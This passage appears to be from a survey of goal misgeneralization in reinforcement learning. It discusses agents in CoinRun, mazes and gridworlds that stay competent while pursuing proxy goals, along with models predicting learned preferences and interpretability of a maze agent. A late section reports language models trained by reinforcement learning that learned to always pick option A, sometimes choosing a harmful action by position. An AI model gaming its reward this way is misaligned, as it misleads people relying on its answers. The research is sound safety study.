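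Suau also cites work on MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model of its task. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model predicts values poorly for policies unlike those it was trained on. But its errors also grew quickly as it predicted further ahead under MuZero's own policy, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain them.

The robots and the T-Maze agents also fail in different ways, because forgetting the signal harms only predictions of reward, while a robot's posture affects its transitions. The robots fell over, but a T-Maze agent that slides onto the purple path should still walk competently to the purple goal. That would be goal misgeneralization, with "the goal on my path" as the objective it pursues. The policy that lost its competence in Langosco and colleagues' maze failed in a third way, getting stuck when its starting position changed because it had memorized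 its route.

### Correlations in the environment and correlations from the policy

In the corridor, as in CoinRun, the designer built the correlation between the coin and the right end into the training environment. In the T-Maze, either signal can occur at every later location, and signal and location become correlated only because the agent uses the signal to choose its route. Suau and colleagues draw the same contrast between their work and that of Langosco and colleagues.

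Their formal definition doesn't separate the two cases. The do-operator covers all merged states, including any that training could never produce, so the abstraction that drops the coin also counts as confounded by the policy "always go right". *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) calls a state reachable if some policy has a chance of encountering it during training. With this notion, a correlation is built in if it holds across all reachable states, and comes from the policy if it holds only across the states that the current policy visits.

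In many real cases, the environment and the agent's own behaviour will both contribute to a misleading correlation. Weltevrede and colleagues give an example with a cross-shaped grid where the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training situations has its own background colour and starting arm, so if the agent always takes the shortest path, the colour perfectly predicts the best action. The environment creates this correlation by tying each colour to one starting arm, but the agent could break it by visiting the other arms, where the colour stays the same and the best action changes. A PPO agent solved all four situations but failed when the background was white. An agent that first explored, and then learned to reach the centre from wherever it had ended up, did much better with white, although it could not have encountered that colour by exploring.

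More exploration is not always better. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to a DQN agent's replay buffer in another gridworld, the agent performed slightly better in new situations, but its value estimates became less accurate. It had seen the random moves without learning how much reward good behaviour would have earned after them, and inaccurate estimates can create further spurious correlations.

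Which remedies can work depends on the source of the correlation. If it is built into the training environment, larger replay buffers and random actions do not help, because every experience the agent could collect has the coin on the right. The designer has to change the training situations, for example by choosing them according to minimax regret. However, varied situations do not protect against correlations created by the agent's own behavior. The T-Maze agent kept seeing both signals until the end of training and still stopped using them where it had to choose a goal.

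## What have experiments on goal misgeneralization found?

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization using modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so agents must handle many different layouts. They trained agents with PPO, normally on 100,000 levels, and then changed one thing about the levels.

| Task | Source of reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did |
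|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right end, next to a wall | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze I | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze II | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
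| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89 per cent comes from 102 trials and leaves out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

### The coin and the cheese

The abstraction from the corridor example, which leaves out the coin's position, would also explain the CoinRun result. As in the corridor, training never distinguished between states that differ only in where the coin is. The coin doesn't block anything, so an agent that ignores it can still dodge enemies and get over obstacles.

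The merging may have been incomplete. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and the agent could only run into it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the right end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which fits complete merging better.

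When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and placing it at random in more levels increased this further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in just the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

The theory would not have predicted this, because an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of its reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that such a nearly optimal policy can exist, but sets aside the question of whether training will find it.

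Varying the goal's position during training helped less in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues widened the region in which the cheese could appear, but the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Training did separate the merged states here, since the agents saw mazes with the cheese in the corner and mazes with it nearby. The agents may have kept going to the corner first because doing so adds only a few steps when the cheese is close to it.

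A further CoinRun test casts doubt on the idea that an agent has a single abstraction. PPO trains two outputs on top of a shared network: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. Neither output depended on the coin, but the critic's estimate depended on being near the wall, while the actor just moved right.

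CoinRun remains the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. This fits the agent's behaviour well in ordinary levels, where the wall stops it, but the experiment with a permeable wall suggests that the actor was moving in a particular direction rather than heading for a location.

### Keys and chests

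In keys and chests, the agent has to know whether there will be a chest for the next key to open. In training there always was, because there were $k$ keys and $2k$ chests. An agent that has opened $j$ chests can hold at most $k-j$ keys, while $2k-j$ chests remain, so there are always at least $k$ more chests than keys in hand. An abstraction that merges states where a key is useful with states where it is surplus does not hurt performance in training, because the surplus states never occur. It also doesn't impair the agent's ability to navigate the maze.

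This example doesn't fit the earlier explanation of goal misgeneralization, in which an abstraction predicts transitions correctly but rewards incorrectly. Opening a chest earns the same reward in the test as in training, but what a key leads to is different, so the change is in the transitions. Picking up a key also never earned any reward, so a reward function that rewards picking up keys would be inconsistent with the agent's experience. It seems more accurate to say that the agent overestimates the value of a key. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys made an attractive proxy because the agent comes across them more often than it earns rewards.

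Some of the agents' behaviour was not competent. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys that the agent holds, and agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those, though they couldn't reach them. An abstraction that merges a key in the maze with a picture of a key would explain this.

### Agents that could have known better

Shah and colleagues added cases that are harder to explain by merged states. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent carries a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while there are monsters. During training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense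 of apples.

The natural explanation, that these agents merged states with monsters and states without, doesn't fully fit the evidence. Moving around the grid is the same in both, but the agents had been rewarded for eating apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. They also didn't ignore the monsters completely. Their behaviour lay between that of an agent that always prefers shields and that of an agent trained on 200-step episodes, whereas an abstraction either merges two states or keeps them apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

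In Tree Gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learns continually, without separate episodes or a test phase. At first it was so bad at chopping that there were usually ten trees, the maximum. It then became good at chopping, cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

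An abstraction that merges states with many trees and states with few would explain the deforestation. The agent's policy had kept it away from states with few trees. The policy also determined which states the agent visited in the Frozen T-Maze, but improvement there narrowed the agent's experience, while here it led the agent to new states. The merged states again differ in their transitions. Chopping a tree gives the same reward however many there are, and walking and chopping still work, but the trees regrow differently.

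The third case used an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It is rewarded for each correct visit and penalised for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often showed it the correct order. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, though it still got past the obstacles easily. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

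Here the abstraction merges states in which the partner is right with states in which it is wrong. Training never included the second kind, so it gave the agent no reason to stop following a partner that led it into penalties. Unlike the coin, the correct order is not visible on the screen, so the agent can infer that the partner is wrong only from the penalties it observes. An adequate abstraction would therefore have to group the agent's histories and keep track of recent penalties.

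### Colour, shape and the random seed

Every training maze in Maze II contained a yellow line, so an agent could learn to approach yellow things, lines, or only yellow lines. Langosco and colleagues' agents chose the yellow gem, as though they treated objects of the same colour as the same thing. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

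Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, a flaw that made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects and used smaller mazes without dead ends. In this version, most of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

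The reason seems to be how the computer represents colour. An image consists of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. To an agent that used the green channel, a green line would look like the goal and a red one would not. In a direct choice between a red and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, which fits this explanation. The relationship explained 56 per cent of the variation between agents, so other factors also mattered.

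The 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the choice of training levels. All learned the training task, but they grouped new objects differently. Of another 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Experiments with a few agents could easily miss such a case. The results also show that an agent's grouping need not match a human category. "Bright in the green channel" groups yellow, green and white objects together, and a person who saw only the original test would have called it a preference for yellow.

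### Which abstraction does training choose?

If each training maze contains one yellow line, grouping objects by shape, colour or colour channel never merges two states that the agent has visited. These abstractions therefore all meet Li, Walsh and Littman's conditions on the training data, and the theorems provide no way to choose between them. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their own framework shows that both the intended and the unintended goal are possible but doesn't predict which one training will produce.

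Research on image classifiers suggests that which features a network relies on depends heavily on how easy they are to learn. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied exclusively on the simplest. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a feature's complexity and the order in which the network learns features affect its internal representations, even when it has learned to compute all the features equally well.

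*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the preference for simple features as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of its exceptions. A rule has to be described only once, but the list of exceptions grows with the data, so a learner should switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once it has seen enough exceptions. This might explain why moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough, since 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 exceptions. But Marty and colleagues tested their theory on supervised learning, so applying it to CoinRun is a guess.

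### Training agents on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the choice of abstraction more systematically. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each with a new layout and a single goal object. The agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. There were 12 possible goal objects, each a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black.

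The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made copies of these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents. For part of the analysis, they added 190 agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

In the test, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between two objects, so their training reward did not determine which one they should choose.

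Their choices were nevertheless consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how well an agent's choices fit a single ranking. Predicting those choices from the agent's training is a separate and harder problem.

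The scores also showed that the agents generally relied more on shape than on colour when they generalized. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds.

The general preference for shape appears to contradict Maze II, where agents seemed to follow colour. But the two experiments used different objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that results can depend heavily on how the image represents them. Each experiment shows that the agents found some features easier to learn than others in that task, but neither supports a general rule about shape and colour.

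### Early goals persist

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents whose training was the same except for that feature.

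The first goal also affected what the agents learned from the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature's score rose, and the new feature's score rose much less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a strong preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. "Go to the red thing" already solves the second task, so learning the new shape helps the agent little. Reversing the order of two goals that share a feature can therefore change an agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

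All 12 single-stage agents had the same architecture and learned the same kind of task, and the copies in the second stage could all master the same new goal. Their different preferences therefore came from what they had learned earlier. The theory of abstraction cannot account for this difference because it covers only the present task and the states an agent visits in it.

### Latent policy gradients

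Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of 10 numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. Each object is a list $x$ of 10 zeros and ones that records which of the four colours and six shapes it has. The value of an object to the agent is

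$$v(x)=x^{\top}Sw,$$

where $S$ is a 10-by-10 matrix that Brown and Young fit to the data. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chances of reaching $a$, reaching $b$ and reaching neither are in the proportions $e^{v(a)} : e^{v(b)} : 1$.

To simulate a stage of training on goal $g$ without a distractor, the method starts from the current $w$ and repeatedly adjusts it to increase

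$$J=p+\tau h(p), \qquad p=\frac{e^{v(g)}}{1+e^{v(g)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the goal and $h(p)$ is its entropy, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and the fitted number $\tau$ sets its strength. The gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v(g))\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}g,$$

so $w$ always moves in the direction $S^{\top}g$ and stops when $v(g)=1/\tau$. The second stage then starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

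It follows that a stage of training changes the value of any object $x$ by

$$\Delta v(x)=\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v(g)\right)\frac{x^{\top}SS^{\top}g}{g^{\top}SS^{\top}g}.$$

The fraction is the similarity of $x$ to the goal, as measured by $SS^{\top}$. The bracket is how much the goal's value still has to rise. If the agent already values the goal because of a feature it learned earlier, the bracket is small and the new features gain little. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which partly inspired the method, predicts a similar effect called blocking.

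The table illustrates this with a simulation that uses Brown and Young's fitted values of $SS^{\top}$ and $\tau$ (0.698). The simulation starts from $w=0$, a small simplification, and runs each stage to completion. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

| Simulated training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
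| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The cross shape accounts for two thirds of the value of a red cross, but red accounts for more than half the value of a red diamond. If the agent learns about the red diamond first, the cross shape has a value of 0.36 instead of 0.97. If it learns about the red cross first, the cross shape keeps a value of 0.82. If the agent trains on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the blue diamond is still worth 1.30, close to the red cross's 1.43. Faced with both, the simulated agent would go to the red cross 47 per cent of the time and the blue diamond 41 per cent.

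### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young measured prediction error as the KL divergence of the predictions from the agents' actual choices, which is zero when the two match exactly. They compared the method with a "memoryless" version that uses only the last stage of training and a "simultaneous" version that uses both stages but ignores their order.

| Method | Fitted to all 298 agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
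|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No method that adds up the values of features could achieve an error below 0.125 on the full data, even with separate values for each agent. Latent policy gradients therefore achieved 89 per cent of the possible improvement over predicting equal chances, using 57 fitted numbers across all the agents. The error hardly increased on training histories that Brown and Young had left out of the fitting. In perhaps the most impressive result, shown in the last column, the method predicted the effects of two stages of training after being fitted to the effects of only one.

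The comparison also shows that knowing the first goal is much more useful than knowing the order of the goals. The memoryless version achieved 67 per cent of the possible improvement, while the simultaneous version achieved 88 per cent. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

Latent policy gradients correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 87.71 per cent of the time on the full data, and 79.03 per cent after excluding the outcome in which the agent reaches neither object. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73 per cent for Elo scores, which also concerns the choice between two objects. An agent's other choices therefore predict what it will do better than its training history does, though the history still predicts it well.

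Each training history had only one agent, so an agent's unusual preference could be due to its random seed. Averages over many agents are more reliable. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one architecture and one kind of maze, and they point out that the strong influence of shape reflects a known bias of convolutional networks, the type they used. The assumption that values add up across features suits objects made of a colour and a shape, but may not suit more complicated goals.

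### A coin for language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment on language models much like the CoinRun experiment. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always as option A. They tested these models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, and compared them with models that had trained on shuffled options.

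Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered about 67 per cent of the test problems correctly after training on shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, close to chance. In that second training, choosing A was the only way to earn the reward on any question, so an abstraction that merges all the questions into one state satisfies even model-irrelevance. The questions differ in which option is correct only when the options are shuffled, as they are in the test.

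The models kept their ability to reason, as the earlier agents had kept their ability to navigate. They often worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 19 per cent of answers according to an automatic check of the final number, and in 66 per cent according to another language model that judged the reasoning. The gap leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but without biased training the figures were 0 and 6 per cent. As with the actor and critic in CoinRun, it is hard to say that such a model has one abstraction, because its reasoning distinguishes between questions that its choice of answer treats as the same.

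The habit also spread to unrelated questions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful action and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful action 84 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but it clearly shows the model choosing by position rather than content.

Susceptibility varied between models and didn't depend on size alone. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent. A model's tendencies before the biased training may matter too. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when a model mixes several fixed policies and some of them tie for the highest reward, training increases the lead of whichever of the tied policies had more weight at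 the start. A model that already solves most problems might therefore go on solving them, although Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, some models went back to answering normally, but others kept choosing A too often. In two of the runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions, a type that appeared in neither stage of its training.

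## Does the theory describe what neural networks learn?

The theory of abstraction assumes a function $\phi$ that puts every ground state into exactly one group. Lehnert and Littman could write down this function for their combination locks, but nobody can write one for a network that plays CoinRun. The network turns each image into thousands of numbers and those numbers into action probabilities, and two different images almost never produce exactly the same numbers. If we apply the definition literally, the network merges almost no states, so theorems about merged states don't apply to it.

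A network's responses can also differ only slightly between states. Suppose that moving the coin from right to left lowers a corridor agent's chance of stepping right from 0.95 to 0.90. The agent has not merged the two states, but it still misses nine out of ten coins on the left. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues were somewhat similar, since the coin still had some influence on them.

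Watching the agent may not reveal what it has merged either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, even for an observer who knows what the agent is maximising and has seen the results of every action in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. Two causal models of the patients fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for new patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level.

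| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, under the first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, under the second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Agents guided by the two models both pick treatment 1 in training, but only one agent keeps picking it afterwards. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action in the new situation. The condition is easier to meet if the changed variable often took its new value during training. The coin in the corridor was never on the left during training, so the corridor case lacks this advantage, even though it would be most useful there.

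### Defining the partition by what the policy responds to

One reply is to stop looking for a partition inside the network and define it by the policy $\pi$:

$$\phi_\pi(s_1)=\phi_\pi(s_2) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \pi(a\mid s_1)=\pi(a\mid s_2)\ \text{for every action } a.$$

Every policy has such a partition, whatever its architecture, and an experimenter can test for it by changing one variable and measuring how the action probabilities respond. Graded responses require a tolerance. A common measure is the KL divergence,

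$$D=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_1)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_1)}{\pi(a\mid s_2)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 0.017, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.10 gives 1.76, so it is reasonable to call the first agent nearly blind to the coin. Where to put the cut-off is a matter of judgement, and as with other approximate abstractions, closeness alone doesn't settle which states belong together.

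The reply removes much of the theory's explanatory power. Saying that the agent stepped right because it had merged the two states is now just another way of saying that it acted the same in both. The claim becomes informative again if someone measures the partition in some states and uses it to predict behaviour in others.

Grouping states by the agent's action also gives up most of the guarantees. An agent that always picks one of two actions has at most two groups under this definition, however well it plays. If its policy is optimal, the grouping meets $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the weakest of Li, Walsh and Littman's conditions and the one their planning theorem excludes. The earlier argument about why an agent stays competent while pursuing the wrong reward requires a partition that preserves transitions, and identical actions in two states are no evidence that the same things will happen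 next.

Behaviour reveals more about transitions when an agent can take instructions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as visiting certain states in a certain order. They offer it a choice between two goals and observe which one it sets out to achieve. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so enough of these choices reveal the transition probabilities. If the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy is at most $\delta$ on goals with up to $n$ steps, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

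$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=51$, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition with probability one half, so an agent this capable cannot ignore differences between states that greatly affect what happens next. For an event with probability 0.01, however, the bound is 0.021, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action.

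The theorem supports the idea that a competent agent's abstraction preserves transitions, but not that it preserves rewards, because the experimenter supplies the goals and there is no hidden goal to discover. A CoinRun agent, by contrast, takes no instructions. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely.

### What the architecture settles

To say which ground states an agent has merged, we first need to know what the ground states are. Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that we can't choose them freely, for example by describing the same corridor with either six states or six million. An agent's designer decides how to encode its observations and actions. If the current observation and action are enough to predict the next observation, those encodings and the environment's dynamics determine the MDP. Turner's example is the "game over" screen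 that appears in Pac-Man after a ghost catches the player. Whether that screen is one state or an astronomical number of them is a factual question about the encoding. It is one state, because the agent receives a single screen and no reward function over screens could distinguish between supposed variants of it.

One objection is that the subjective choice has only moved to the design of the encoding. A designer could encode Pac-Man in three states, or give the agent a record of all its past actions. That record wouldn't change the game, but it would make every history a separate state, so a reward function could favour any sequence of moves. Turner's argument still holds for an agent somebody has built, since that agent has one encoding, but it doesn't show that the designer chose a good one.

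For goal misgeneralization, the encoding limits what the agent can distinguish. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, shrinking the image made some lines invisible, so certain states were merged before learning began and no amount of training could have separated them. But the encoding doesn't determine which of the remaining differences the agent learns to ignore, as CoinRun shows.

Between the encoding and the action lie the network's hidden layers, whose activations we can write as $h(s)$. If the actions depend on the state only through a given layer, then

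$$h(s_1)=h(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(\cdot\mid s_1)=\pi(\cdot\mid s_2),$$

and the reverse need not hold. A network can keep two states apart internally and still act the same way in both. "The agent has merged these states" can therefore describe quite different networks.

| What the network does with the coin's place | Can a reader of its activations find it? | Does moving the coin change the action? | Does editing the activations for the coin change the action? |
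|---|---|---|---|
| Never computes it | No | No | There is nothing to edit |
| Computes it but does not use it | Yes | No | No |
| Uses it, but something else often outweighs it | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Lehnert and Littman's agents could not get back the dial that their abstraction had removed, but a network that still computes the variable it needs could in principle recover from a failed transfer by changing only how later layers use that variable. In Abel's terms, the best policy over such a network's internal states may lose no value, even though its current policy has high regret.

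### The signal in the T-Maze

Suau and colleagues present the results of their signal-switching test in the T-Maze as heatmaps of "learned state representations". The test is sound evidence that the policy stopped responding to the signal, but it measures only the network's outputs. The network receives the last ten observations, so on a direct route to the goal its input still includes the signal when the agent has to choose. The heatmaps don't show whether the network's two hidden layers of 128 units each still carry the signal. The theorem on policy confounding concerns variables that a representation leaves out. The experiment establishes the slightly weaker claim that the agent acts as though its representation had left the signal out.

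### A maze agent that knows where the cheese is

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. This network has 3.5 million parameters and trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square.

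Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes split predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the length of the walk, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close on the screen.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels had high values at the cheese's location. To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the values in them with values recorded in another maze. The most likely action at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore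 affect behaviour mainly, though not purely, by representing the cheese's location.

Editing these channels could also steer the agent. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location.

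The simplest abstraction account, in which the agent has discarded the cheese's location, is wrong for this agent, because its hidden layer distinguishes mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. The agent also tends to head for the corner, and this tendency sometimes outweighs the information about the cheese. When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored the location those values implied, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

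The network does not seem to represent the cheese and the corner simply as opposite ends of a single scale. Mini and colleagues computed the difference that cheese makes to the layer's activations. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar difference for the corner had an effect when added but none when subtracted. Applying both changes at once produced both effects.

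However, this network is a poor test of the corridor case. The cheese moved within its region during training, so tracking it was useful. An agent trained with the cheese always in the same cell would not have needed to track it, and might well have no cheese channels. The merged-state explanation remains plausible for that agent, but no one has yet tested it by examining such an agent's internals.

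*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that such checks are feasible. It studies a network that learned to push boxes without a built-in model of its world. Linear probes of the network's activations, the smallest with 160 parameters, recovered which squares the agent would step on later and which way it would push the boxes. A probe that small is unlikely to have computed the plan itself.

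### When does an agent have a goal?

If the partition is uncertain, one could try to define goal misgeneralization without it. Langosco and colleagues made one attempt by comparing agents with devices. In their small maze, this method gave each of the two competent policies a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave the policy that had memorised a route a probability of 0.07.

Each candidate reward in that test was for reaching a particular square, with one for every accessible square. The calculation therefore detects that a trajectory heads somewhere, but the low reward is needed to distinguish an agent that follows the goal from one that returns to a remembered spot. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over rewards is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. However, the definition does apply to agents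 with no explicit goal or search process inside them.

A rival account explains goal misgeneralization as causal confusion. The learner mistakes something that accompanies the cause of its reward for the cause itself, typically because the substitute is easier to learn. On this account, an agent trained for goal $c_1$ misgeneralizes if, in a new setting, it does better at some other goal $c_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[M_{c_2}]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[M_{c_1}],$$

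where each $M$ measures success at a goal, such as the fraction of episodes in which the agent reaches it. In the corridor with the coin on the left, the agent succeeds at reaching the right end every time and at reaching the coin never, so it qualifies. No priors are needed. But a list of goals is, and easy ones cause trouble. "Leave the starting cell" is a goal at which almost any agent does better than at the one it trained for, so a designer has to compare success at $c_2$ with success at other goals too.

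The accounts agree about the corridor but disagree about the maze agent. The agent reached the cheese most of the time across the mazes that Mini and colleagues analysed, so it would not be misgeneralizing under the causal definition. It might be if only mazes with the cheese far away were considered. The network also tracks the cheese, which fits poorly with the idea that it has mistaken the corner for the cause of its reward. An account based on responses can at least describe the agent as distinguishing some mazes by the cheese's location and treating others as the same.

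In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such definition can be objective. They consider a mouse in a maze and ask whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Each added detail gives a slightly different goal, and observing the mouse can't distinguish them all. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is as optimal as a determined one. Examining a system's internals doesn't remove the difficulty, because a classifier that detects goals from activations must be trained on examples somebody has already labelled. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

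Most of this criticism is compatible with treating the pursued objective as a description of behaviour. "The agent pursues the right-hand end" can predict behaviour well in corridors with the coin in either place, even if it isn't the agent's one true goal. The criticism does rule out a common shortcut, which is to infer a goal from how an agent behaves in a few new situations and then assume that this goal will predict what it does in quite different ones.

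### Language models trained in stages

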